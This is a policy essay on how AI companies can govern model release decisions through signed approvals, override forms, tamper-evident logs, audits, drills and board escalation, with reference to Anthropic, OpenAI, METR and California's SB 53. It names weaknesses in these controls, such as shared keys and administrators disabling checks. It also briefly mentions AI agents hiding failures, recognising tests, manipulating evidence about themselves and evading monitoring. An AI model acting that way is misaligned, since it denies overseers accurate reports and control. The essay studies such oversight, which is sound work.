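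GovAI suggested that Anthropic require board approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level, and thought this would be a relatively small burden. Requiring approval only for overrides would be a smaller burden, since directors would review only the launches that had failed a criterion. But this would depend on the gatekeeper identifying those failures correctly, so a cautious company could require board approval in both cases.

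### Making the servers refuse

A determined executive can ignore a written rule, but will find it harder to get around a server that won't load a model without a valid digital signature. The signer approves a file by signing it with a private key that only they hold, and software uses the matching public key to check who signed it. If anyone alters the file afterwards, the signature no longer matches.

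Before a launch, software would compute a short fingerprint of the model's weights, filter settings and list of permitted users. The gatekeeper would check that these matched what the testers had examined, then sign the fingerprint with a key stored on a hardware device. Servers would not run a model without that signature.

An override would need two other keys, one held by the chief executive and one by the chair of the safety committee. Servers would accept this pair only with an expiry date no more than 14 days away, and would alert every director as soon as someone used the pair. The servers would check the date every hour and return to the previous model when it passed. The gatekeeper would never have to sign for a launch they opposed, and the records would always distinguish an override from an ordinary approval.

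AI companies already use or have planned similar controls to prevent theft of model weights. In 2024 Anthropic planned to make access to weights temporary and to require a prompt on a hardware device, a written justification and an employee's approval. OpenAI lists approval by several people among its protections for unreleased weights. Applying such controls to launches would mean requiring one of the approvals to come from someone outside the product team.

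Shared access defeats all of this. If the gatekeeper lends the device to a deputy before a holiday, the servers will accept the deputy's signature as the gatekeeper's, much as Bayer's control system accepted anyone at a supervisor's open login. Each deputy therefore needs a separate key. The device should also require a PIN, so that someone who finds it in a drawer can't use it.

Administrators are a less obvious weakness, since they may be able to add a key to the accepted list or switch off the check entirely. Changing the list or the check should require two people, including one from the gatekeeper's staff, and should alert the board. The chief executive could still order both people to cooperate, but that would involve more people and leave more evidence.

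Keys also can't protect copies of the model on machines that don't check signatures. When Microsoft tried out GPT-4 in India, a signature check on OpenAI's servers would have made no difference if Microsoft ran the model on its own servers. So a partner has to install the same check before it receives the weights.

### A completed form

In this invented case, a company wants to release a model that finds flaws in software. A filter is supposed to block requests for working attack code. No more than 1 percent of testers' attempts to get past it were allowed to succeed, but 3 percent did.

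| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failed criterion | At most 1% of test attempts may obtain attack code. Testers succeeded in 60 of 2,000 attempts, or 3% |
| Gatekeeper's refusal | 1 March 2027. "The filter misses requests split across several messages. I expect a fix in three weeks." |
| Ground | Waiting would harm outsiders. Criminals are exploiting a type of flaw in hospital software that the current model misses and the new one finds |
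| Access | 500 vetted hospitals and software suppliers, for work on their own systems. No fine-tuning |
| Compensating measures | A second monitor reads whole conversations. It caught 42 of the 60 successful attempts, leaving 18, or 0.9%. After five blocked attempts, the system suspends the account until a person reviews it |
| Known weakness | With only 18 successes to count, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.4% |
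| Start and expiry | 8 March, 9 a.m., to 22 March, 9 a.m. Customers then return to the current model |
| Early withdrawal | Any confirmed release of attack code to an attacker, or ten minutes without the second monitor |
| Renewal | Once, for up to 14 days, if the whole safety committee agrees after seeing new test results |
| Financial interests | Chief executive: shares. Committee chair: none |
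| Signatures | Chief executive, to request. Committee chair, to approve. Head of security operations, to confirm that the compensating measures work |
| Notice | Sent to all directors on 4 March by the gatekeeper, with the refusal attached |

The committee chair should closely examine the 0.9 percent figure, which seems to bring the model back within its limit. The testers designed their attempts to beat only the filter, whereas real attackers would also adapt to the second monitor. If the company thinks the monitor has solved the problem, it can repeat the full test with both protections running and ask for ordinary approval, but until then the model still counts as having failed.

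Suspending accounts probably helps more than the second monitor. If each attempt has an independent 0.9 percent chance of success, someone who can try 100 times has about a 60 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Suspending the account after five blocked attempts lowers that chance to 4.4 percent. Without the second monitor, each attempt would have a 3 percent chance of success, and suspension would still limit the overall chance to 14 percent.

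This works only if a suspended user can't open another account. OpenAI lists identity checks as a possible safeguard against this, and they are much easier to run for 500 known organisations than for millions of people. Security staff doing legitimate work will also trigger some suspensions, so the company needs enough reviewers to restore those accounts quickly.

### When a competitor has already launched

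Executives may argue that holding a model back achieves little if a competitor already sells something just as dangerous. This argument concerns marginal risk, the risk that one company's model adds to what other models already pose. OpenAI and Anthropic both allow this argument, under different conditions.

| | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | A competitor has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI has rigorously confirmed this | The risk from the whole industry's models is high, and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead |
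| Limits | OpenAI must not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and must stay more protective than the competitor | No equivalent limits |
| What it must explain | That it is adjusting its safeguards, with information to show that they are still stronger | How competitors compare, how this affected the decision, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to warn the public and seek regulation |
| Who approves | The chief executive or a delegate, as usual | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if marginal risk plays a "major role" |

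A good rule would combine OpenAI's tighter limits on how far it may weaken its safeguards with Anthropic's stronger check on who decides, and it would close a gap in each. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. Competition can therefore affect an ordinary recommendation without OpenAI having to meet the special conditions or announce anything. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify who decides whether marginal risk played a "major" role. If the chief executive does, the company could avoid the vote by describing the role as minor in a report.

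The case for accepting competition as a ground for an override is strongest when the competitor's model is equally capable and has no protection. Criminals would use that model anyway, and delaying release would deprive honest customers of a safer product. Karnofsky adds that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat another company's pause as an opportunity.

But the extra risk may be larger than it looks. Suppose 1,000 people each make one harmful request to a company whose filter blocks 99 percent of them. Everyone it blocks then tries once with a competitor, whose filter blocks 80 percent. Ten people succeed with the first company and 198 with the competitor, for a total of 208. If the first company relaxes its filter to block only 85 percent, which is still stricter than the competitor's, 150 people succeed with the first company and 170 with the competitor, for a total of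 320.

If the competitor blocked nothing, all 1,000 people would succeed whatever the first company did. So the argument depends on whether the competitor's safeguards still stop anyone, and a company can't establish that by showing that its own are stricter. A company that cites competition to justify an override should have to include this kind of estimate on the form.

Executives would have good reason to underestimate the marginal risk. GovAI warns that an escape clause creates an incentive to argue that this risk is low even when it isn't. The evidence is also poor, since companies rarely know much about each other's protections. Anthropic admits that it will often lack enough information to tell whether its commitments about competitors apply.

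One of those commitments would require more caution. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The policy defines "highly capable" by the threshold for automating AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors in November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In a system card dated the day before, Anthropic said its newest released model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". If a highly capable model is imminent, whether Anthropic has to delay depends mainly on what it believes about its competitors, which outsiders can't easily check.

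The original plan for such policies included openness about these decisions. METR proposed in 2023 that a company which kept going because of its competitors should tell its employees, board and state authorities that it was no longer developing AI safely. Karnofsky, who worked on that proposal, now doubts that such an announcement would alarm anyone. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections because it could no longer argue convincingly that one risk was low. More than nine months later, after an expensive randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects companies to spend a long time in this "grey zone", where a warning could look like a false alarm.

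That is a good reason not to count on public alarm, but a weaker reason to skip telling the board, because directors can halt a launch without first proving that the danger is high. Anthropic's Trust can also act in such a case. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the August report covered both absolute and marginal risk, and that the Trust could have requested an outside review but hadn't. He thought it should next time.

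A company that accepts competition as a ground for an override should count only models that competitors have already released, since what a competitor might do next month could justify almost any launch. Losing customers should never be a ground. The whole board should have to approve the override, and it should end if the competitor withdraws its model or fixes the safeguards.

### Releases that nobody can take back

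Most of these conditions depend on being able to withdraw the model. Keys and expiry dates have no effect on published weights, so releasing the weights for 14 days makes them available permanently.

Suppose a model has a 0.01 percent chance each day of helping to cause a disaster. The total chance is about 0.14 percent over a 14-day override and about 17 percent over five years. The daily chance wouldn't stay constant. It might fall as defences improve or rise as people learn to remove the model's safeguards, but the company could do little to change it.

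The rule should therefore forbid overrides for releasing weights. This ban should create less pressure to misreport test results than a ban on all overrides would, because executives can still offer the model through the company's own servers, with an override if necessary, and publish the weights once the model passes. That fits Karnofsky's view that safety goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable.

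The drawback is that some researchers and small companies need the weights themselves, perhaps because they can't send private data to someone else's server, and they would have to wait for the model to pass. The company could shorten the wait by testing models intended for open release first.

Even a model on the company's own servers can have effects that last after the company withdraws it. If a customer obtains attack code on day three, switching the model off on day 14 doesn't delete the code. Expiry only limits how many people can obtain such code, so the form also restricts access and requires the system to suspend accounts.

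Internal deployment can leave lasting effects too. A model that spends two weeks working on the company's software may have changed thousands of files, including some in the systems that monitor other models. It may also have produced training data for its successor. Before approving an override for internal deployment, the committee should require a record of everything the model changes and deny the model access to anything staff couldn't restore.

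## Recording and auditing overrides

An override rule is of little use if nobody can find out when people ignore it. The company needs a log of its gatekeeper's decisions and an auditor who compares that log with what the company launched.

### What goes in the log

An industrial plant logs bypasses of its safety systems, but an AI company should log every decision at its release gate, including routine approvals. If it logged only overrides, a director who saw three in a year couldn't tell whether leaders had overruled three of four refusals or three of forty.

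| Field | Contents | Problem it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Fingerprint of the weights, filter settings and list of users | A later change that nobody approved |
| Criteria | The version in force, with its date | Edits made after the results arrived |
| Evidence | Each report the gatekeeper read, when they opened it, and which tests were missing | A decision made before the tests finished |
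| Decision | Approval, refusal, extension or exemption, with a name and time | A decision by someone without the authority |
| Dissent | Objections in the objectors' own words | A summary that softened them |
| Override | The signed form, and when each director received it | An override that only executives knew about |
| Expiry and closure | The end date, and a server record that the model is off | An entry closed while the model still runs |

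An entry should open when a product team asks for approval. If it opened only when the gatekeeper answered, a team that heard informally that it would be refused could withdraw its request before any refusal was recorded.

An empty dissent field could mean that the reviewers all agreed or that nobody asked them. The gatekeeper's staff should ask each reviewer by name whether they object, and record the answer even if it is no. OpenAI's framework doesn't mention recording the objections of individual members of its advisory group, so a panel that split four to three could look unanimous in the record.

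### Who can change it and who can read it

The gatekeeper's staff enter decisions in a log, and the deployment software automatically adds launches and withdrawals. Anyone who took part in a decision can attach a comment. Nobody can edit or delete an entry, so a correction is a new entry that refers to the old one.

Software can make tampering visible by storing in each log entry a fingerprint of the previous entry. If someone changes entry 12 from "refused" to "approved", its fingerprint changes and no longer matches the copy in entry 13. An administrator who controlled the whole log could still hide the change by recomputing every later fingerprint. The software should therefore send the newest fingerprint each evening to the chair of the safety committee and to an outside auditor, whose copies the administrator can't alter. This method reveals changed entries but can't detect decisions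 that nobody recorded.

Directors, the gatekeeper and the auditor should be able to read everything. Staff who worked on a model should also see its log entry, since they are the most likely to notice a missing test. Some details, such as a working method for getting past a filter, are too dangerous to share that widely. The company can keep those in a restricted file and put only the file's cryptographic hash in the log.

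People who are allowed to read a log may never read it. NASA logged its waivers for the shuttle's booster seals, but the managers above Mulloy didn't know about them. The software should therefore send the directors a record of every override.

### Finding overrides that nobody logged

It is better for an auditor to start with what is running and look for its approval, because an audit that starts with the approvals will miss any launch that had none.

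Suppose that in one quarter a company's servers ran 340 different combinations of model, filter settings and permitted users, and 331 of them matched an approval. Of the other nine, six ran only on test machines with no users, and two were approved launches whose fingerprints somebody forgot to update. The last was a preview that a sales team gave to a large customer without approval, which is the kind of override the auditor was looking for.

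The comparison has to include the filter settings. For almost a year, Anthropic's filters that block help with biological weapons didn't run on its contractors' traffic. An auditor who checked only which models were in use could have found nothing wrong.

For security reasons, companies already collect much of the data needed to audit overrides. In 2024 Anthropic planned to centralise its security logs and monitor access to model weights. Its current policy includes a goal, "eyes on everything", of logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for problems, including worrying behaviour by insiders. The company could use the same search to find launches without approval. People should check a sample of what the AI passes as harmless, because Anthropic warns in the policy that highly capable models might manipulate the evidence about themselves.

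The auditor should take these records directly from the systems that create them, because the deployment team could leave something out of a file it prepared. The auditor can also find unapproved launches by checking other departments' records, such as finance records that show a customer being billed for a model with no approval. The auditor can't check a partner's servers unless the contract allows it.

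Dates can also show that a release was approved before the evidence was available. For each launch, the auditor lists when the company fixed the criteria, when testing began and ended, when the gatekeeper opened the results, and when the first user got access. If testing ended on 12 May but users had the model on 9 May, someone has to explain why. The reason may be innocent. For example, an employee may have saved the report again to correct a typo, which changed its date.

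For an internal launch, a useful date to record is the day most employees could use the model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR obtained such dates when it studied Anthropic. These dates show how long a model was used inside the company before the public heard of it, if it ever did.

Neither method catches a test report that somebody slanted to get a pass, or a habit that staff no longer notice, like the Bayer operators' bypass at start-up. To find these, the auditor has to interview staff. "Which launch this year had the least testing, and what did you leave out?" is harder to evade than "Did you follow the process?", which people can answer with a simple yes. The auditor should choose whom to interview, talk to them separately and include a few people who have changed teams, because they have less reason to protect their old team.

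### Measures and how they mislead

A board will want figures it can track each quarter. Four are useful, but staff can improve all four without making the gate better.

| Measure | What a high figure suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides per stop | Leaders don't respect refusals | It falls if the gatekeeper gives up refusing |
| Overdue overrides | Failed models stay in use after their permission ends | It falls if staff close the entry and leave the model on |
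| Renewals | Temporary permissions are becoming permanent | It falls if executives loosen the criterion instead |
| Unmatched deployments | Launches are avoiding the gate | It rises when the auditor gets better records |

Suppose leaders overrule four of the gatekeeper's 20 refusals in one year and none of five the next. The override rate has fallen from 20 percent to zero, but perhaps only because the gatekeeper decided that arguing was pointless and approved models that would have been refused the year before. Directors can check by asking how many requests the gatekeeper received each year and whether models with similar test results got the same answer in both years.

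The number of unmatched deployments found will probably jump in the first year of serious auditing. If directors treat the increase as a failure by the audit team, the team will learn to search less thoroughly.

Zero is the hardest figure to interpret. Suppose leaders made five overrides last year, and each had only a 20 percent chance of reaching the log. The chance that the log contains none of them is

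0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

A company with five overrides and very poor records would thus report zero overrides about one year in three. A zero also means little if the gatekeeper refused no releases, because there was nothing to override. A director who sees one should ask how many refusals there were and what the auditor did to find overrides outside the log.

### How many releases to check

If an auditor examines 30 releases and finds no unlogged overrides, the auditor can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above roughly one in ten. If each release had a probability *p* of involving an unlogged override, the chance of 30 clean results would be (1 − *p*)³⁰, which equals 5 percent when *p* is about 9.5 percent.

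| Releases checked, all clean | Highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A company with six major releases a year needs five years to reach 30, and by then its models, its rules and probably some of its executives will have changed. The figures also assume that the auditor always recognises a hidden override. An auditor who spots half of them could rule out only hidden-override rates above 19 percent.

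Checking only a sample of so few releases adds to the uncertainty. If one of the 30 hid an override and the auditor checked ten at random, the auditor would have a two-in-three chance of missing it. So a company with few major releases should have all of them checked. If the checks are thorough, the auditor then knows how many of the 30 hid an override, and the 10 percent applies only to future releases.

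Auditing a sample is reasonable for small changes, such as adjustments to a filter. If a company makes 3,000 of these a year and a random 300 are clean, the rate of bad changes is probably below 1 percent. That still allows for up to 30 bad changes, so the auditor should also check some that look suspicious, such as any made in the week before a launch.

### Drills with a release that should fail

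A company can test its gate, much as a plant tests its valves, by submitting a release that the gatekeeper ought to refuse.

The chair of the safety committee and the auditor could run a drill with a release request for an old model in which one result misses its limit, such as a filter that lets 3 percent of attacks through when the criterion allows 1 percent. The chair first has the servers block that model's fingerprint, so a mistaken approval can't release it to users. A product manager then submits the request like any other, and the gatekeeper's staff aren't told it is a drill. Afterwards, the chair and the auditor check whether the gatekeeper refused, how long that took, and whether the log contains the refusal in its original wording.

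In another drill, someone can request an override lasting 30 days, which the servers should reject if the maximum is 14. The committee chair can also have a model launched without a request, on a machine with no users, to find out whether the auditor notices.

Passing a few drills is weak evidence, because a true failure rate as high as 45 percent is still plausible after five passes in five drills. Drills also lack the pressure of a real launch, with customers waiting and a date already announced. The chief executive can add some of that pressure by taking part and pushing for quick approval. Staff may resent the deception, so the company should tell them that drills take place, without saying when, and should never punish anyone for failing one.

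OpenAI's original 2023 framework called for safety drills to rehearse emergencies. In 2025 OpenAI gave the drills lower priority. It said it was moving to a more durable approach, in which people continually attack its safeguards to find weaknesses (red-teaming) and assess how well the safeguards work. This makes sense for filters and monitoring, since a yearly exercise would soon be out of date. But attacking a filter doesn't show whether a gatekeeper will block a model's release, or whether an executive will accept that decision.

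Outsiders can run the technical exercises. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, according to a summary alongside Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

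### What outside reviewers have reached so far

Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to check whether the company followed the main procedures in its policy. The policy limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer both approved a Risk Report and sent the internal feedback to the board, but would not ask whether they should have approved it.

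External reviewers of the Risk Reports do examine the reasoning. The policy has them comment on whether a report contains enough information, how strong its analysis is, where they disagree with it, and whether its redactions are justified. Anthropic began the practice with a 2025 pilot, for which it shared redacted and unredacted drafts (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

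These reviews have been critical. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. METR considered a staff survey cited in the report weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, and that METR didn't review whether leaving it out was appropriate.

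The August report raised a more serious problem. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

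Such a small difference wouldn't normally matter, but a doubling of the rate of progress is central to Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR later wrote that it looked as if Anthropic had crossed it (in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). People who saw only the public report had little reason to suspect that the result was so close.

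METR published its review alongside a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For that study, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

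The study didn't look for overrides, so it is better evidence of how much access an outsider can get than of how Anthropic runs its gate. Anthropic could decline individual requests. Bot Mutiny reports that, partway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed this, and an auditor looking for overrides should likewise publish a list of every request the company declined, since a declined request may be the most important one.

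Access widened in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) describes six researchers with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Amodei had said that embedded evaluators should report incidents and verify that a company keeps its safety commitments. The six researchers could check launches against approvals if their tools include the deployment records.

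All of these arrangements are voluntary. OpenAI promises outside testing only if it decides that a model needs it and a third party is available. Illinois will be the first American state to require independent audits. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to have one every year, starting in 2028. A company covered by the law won't be able to stop inviting auditors after a bad report, but by 2028 it may have made two more years of release decisions without an audit.

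### When the evidence is secret

Companies have real reasons to limit what auditors publish. For the November study, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" (both quoted by Brinsa).

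This reasoning applies well to training methods but poorly to most of an override log. A competitor can't learn how to train a model from knowing that a company refused six releases last year and overruled one refusal. The company can publish the numbers of requests, refusals, overrides, renewals and unmatched deployments, and let the auditor confirm them. A description of a failed safeguard is more sensitive because criminals could use it, but the company can publish it after fixing the fault.

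The terms have improved in one respect. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the review, although Anthropic made no redactions. Сизов reports that under the October arrangement, Anthropic can't block publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data or model architecture. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

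### Auditors who need the company's goodwill

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and too closely tied to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

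METR also has financial and career ties to AI companies. It took no payment for the November study, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models, and METR says several AI companies have given it access and tokens (units of model use) for its evaluations, research and engineering. One member of the November team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

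METR criticised Anthropic in May and again in November, and it got more access in between. This is evidence against the idea that METR can't risk offending the company. But outsiders can't know what METR might have written if it had no access to lose, and a finding that a chief executive had hidden an override would strain the relationship far more than a dispute about a survey.

A company can make its auditor less dependent on it. A board committee, not the executives, should appoint the auditor for a fixed term of several years and pay a fixed fee. If the company ends the contract early, both sides should have to explain why to a regulator. The auditor's staff should agree not to take a job at the company for a year or two after the audit. These measures don't increase the number of qualified auditors, and a rule excluding everyone with friends in the industry might leave very few.

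### A complete log at an unsafe company

A company can keep flawless records, pass a procedural audit, and still make bad release decisions. If its criteria are weak, every model passes, so there are no overrides for the auditor to fault. At OpenAI, the chief executive could also launch a model against the advisory group's advice and pass a procedural audit, because the framework allows such a launch.

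Counting breaches doesn't help much, because they vary widely in importance. When Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in 2024, the shortfalls it found included a round of tests that finished three days late and tests in one area that weren't designed to establish the safety margin its policy required for a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic judged that both posed minimal risk. Each would count as one breach, but a late test still gives a result, while a missing margin could let a model reach a dangerous level before anyone tests it again.

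An auditor can check whether past approvals were sound by having outside experts repeat a few of the decisions. The auditor gives two experts the evidence for five approvals, without telling them what the company decided or what happened after launch, and asks each whether they would have released the model. Experts often disagree, so one dissent is weak evidence of a bad decision. If both would have refused two of the five, the directors should find out whether the gatekeeper was too lenient or the criteria were too weak, even if the paperwork was complete.

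## Escalating disagreements and unapproved releases

Anyone who objects to a release needs to reach someone who can stop it within hours or days, since an audit may not uncover a bad release until months after launch. Companies need a procedure for this in two situations. In the first, the chief executive wants to launch a model that the gatekeeper has refused to approve. Everyone concerned knows about the dispute, and no user has the model yet. In the second, an employee finds that people are already using a model that nobody approved, and may be the only person who has noticed.

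### When the chief executive overrules the gatekeeper

These steps build on the override rule, under which the chief executive requests an override and the chair of the board's safety committee decides whether to grant it.

1. The gatekeeper refuses in writing and sends the refusal to the chief executive and the product lead the same day.
2. If the product team disputes a test result, a second team checks it within 24 hours and gives both sides its findings.
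3. The chief executive either accepts the refusal, which ends the matter, or requests an override. This step has no deadline, because the model stays unreleased in the meantime.
4. Within two hours of a request, the company secretary sends every director the form, the refusal and any other written dissent. The model can't launch for at least 72 hours after that.
5. The chair hears the gatekeeper without the chief executive present, decides, and gives all the directors the reasons.
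6. If the chair approves but two directors object before the 72 hours end, the board meets within another 72 hours. The model stays unreleased until the board answers.

In the fourth step, the dispute goes to the board automatically. If appealing were left to the gatekeeper, they would have to defy the chief executive a second time. When the head of NASA overruled his chief engineer and chief safety officer in 2006, neither man appealed. They may have accepted his reasons, but a gatekeeper who was afraid to appeal would have behaved the same way. Automatic referral shouldn't overload directors with small disputes, because refusals that the chief executive accepts never reach them.

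The hold exists because directors find it much easier to keep customers waiting than to take a product away from them. It also lets a board block a launch by failing to meet, so the sixth step has a deadline. If the board misses the deadline, the model remains unreleased, which gives the chief executive a strong reason to get the directors to meet. The shorter notice for urgent security fixes still applies.

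A dissent should fit on one page and state the objector's evidence and what result would change their mind. The chief executive may attach a reply but may not edit the page. If the company later asks to renew the override or widen access, the dissent goes with the new request. Otherwise the next decision-maker sees only that someone once approved the model. ExxonMobil's old variance misled people at Torrance in this way.

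### A dispute two days before launch

Suppose a company plans to release a coding agent at 10 a.m. on Thursday. Under the company's criterion, the agent can be released only if it hides a failed step from the user in at most 1 percent of test tasks.

| Time | Event | Earliest launch |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 10 a.m. | Testers report that the agent hid a failure in 12 of 600 tasks, or 2% | Thursday, 10 a.m., if approved |
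| Tuesday, 11 a.m. | The gatekeeper refuses. The product lead replies that the automatic checker misread some tasks | None |
| Wednesday, 11 a.m. | A second team has read all 12 transcripts. The checker was wrong about three, which leaves nine, or 1.5% | None |
| Wednesday, 3 p.m. | The chief executive requests an override because the test is faulty | None |
| Wednesday, 5 p.m. | Every director has the form, the refusal and a note from a tester who suspects that the agent recognised the test | Saturday, 5 p.m. |
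| Thursday, 10 a.m. | The planned launch time passes, and the company tells customers about the delay | Saturday, 5 p.m. |
| Friday, 2 p.m. | After hearing the gatekeeper, the chair approves a 14-day launch to 200 customers | Saturday, 5 p.m. |
| Saturday, 9 a.m. | A second director objects | After the board meets, by Tuesday, 9 a.m. |
| Monday, 10 a.m. | The board refuses, because the faulty checker explains only three of the 12 failures | When the model passes |

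The chief executive gets an answer four days after the planned launch. Most of that delay comes from finishing the tests only 48 hours before the planned date. After a refusal, the steps with deadlines take at most 170 hours (24 + 2 + 72 + 72), or just over seven days. A company that finishes testing ten days before launch could therefore settle most such disputes without moving the date.

### When nobody approved the release

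An employee who suspects that a release is unapproved only has to ask whether an approval exists, not judge whether the model is dangerous. The gatekeeper's staff can answer by comparing the running model with the log.

| Deadline | Step | Who learns of it | What happens to the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | The employee describes what they saw and gets a receipt | The gatekeeper's duty officer and a second recipient | It keeps running |
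| 2 hours | Staff look for a matching approval | The employee | It keeps running if they find one |
| 3 hours | If there is none, the duty officer orders a return to the last approved version | The product lead, the chief executive and the committee chair | Engineers withdraw it |
| 24 hours | Staff preserve the records, list who used the model and check whether the law requires a report | Every director | It stays withdrawn |
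| 7 days | Someone outside the product team explains how the launch happened | The board's safety committee and the employee | It must pass the gate as a new request |

The duty officer needs the authority to order the withdrawal without asking the product lead, who may have approved the launch or be asleep. If the older version has a security hole, the officer can restrict access to the new one instead.

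Many reporting systems ask employees to choose a recipient who isn't involved, but an employee who finds an unapproved preview usually can't tell whether a salesperson arranged it, the gatekeeper let it through or the chief executive ordered it. A safer design sends every report to two people in separate reporting lines, such as the duty officer and an outside lawyer appointed by the board's safety committee. Neither can close a report alone, and the software doesn't send a report to anyone named in it. Two executives who answer to the chief executive don't count as separate when the report is about the chief executive.

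### Reporting channels at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* anonymously or under their own names. Their choice of recipients includes the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient is a member of the board. Anthropic commits to investigating promptly, recording its findings and protecting the person who reported. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

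The board gets an update every quarter on all reports, including those the company found to be unsubstantiated, so directors can notice if managers dismiss every complaint. The board hears sooner only if the company has substantiated a report and it involves a material safety risk. The policy sets no time limit for investigations and doesn't require Anthropic to withdraw a model during one, so an unapproved release could run for weeks before a director learned of it.

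The policy also has no special route for complaints about the chief executive, who has more power than the officer to force a release. An executive who doesn't report to the officer may well report to the chief executive.

OpenAI employees can use the company's Raising Concerns policy to report a possible violation of the *Preparedness Framework* or a problem with how the company applies it. The framework commits OpenAI to tracking and investigating these reports and taking proportionate action on those it substantiates, but it doesn't require anyone to pass them to the board. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "employee escalation" among the ways the company may detect a safety incident. OpenAI then uses an internal plan to determine how severe the incident is and which teams to notify. The published summary doesn't specify whether a launch without approval counts as an incident.

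### Whether the law makes a company report an override

In California, an override by itself is not a reportable incident. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event qualify:

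- someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

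The list doesn't include decisions to launch, however reckless, and even serious failures can fall outside it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Any of those events that hurt nobody was reportable only if it met one of the other definitions, such as the one on deception.

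An override can still break the law in other ways. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks and forbids materially misleading statements about whether they have. They must publish summaries of their risk assessments and of the steps they took under the framework when they deploy a new model. If a chief executive overrode the gate and the company then implied that the model had passed, that statement could be unlawful unless it was reasonable and made in good faith.

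Whether a quiet override breaks state law therefore depends largely on what the company's framework contains. If the framework lets the chief executive accept any risk, he or she can overrule a safety panel without breaching the framework. A quiet override does break the law if the company has published a rule that every override must go to the board. However, the law also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because vague promises are hard to violate.

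Internal use of a model gets less scrutiny than its release. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, except when this is mainly for development or evaluation. A large developer sends the state a confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default.

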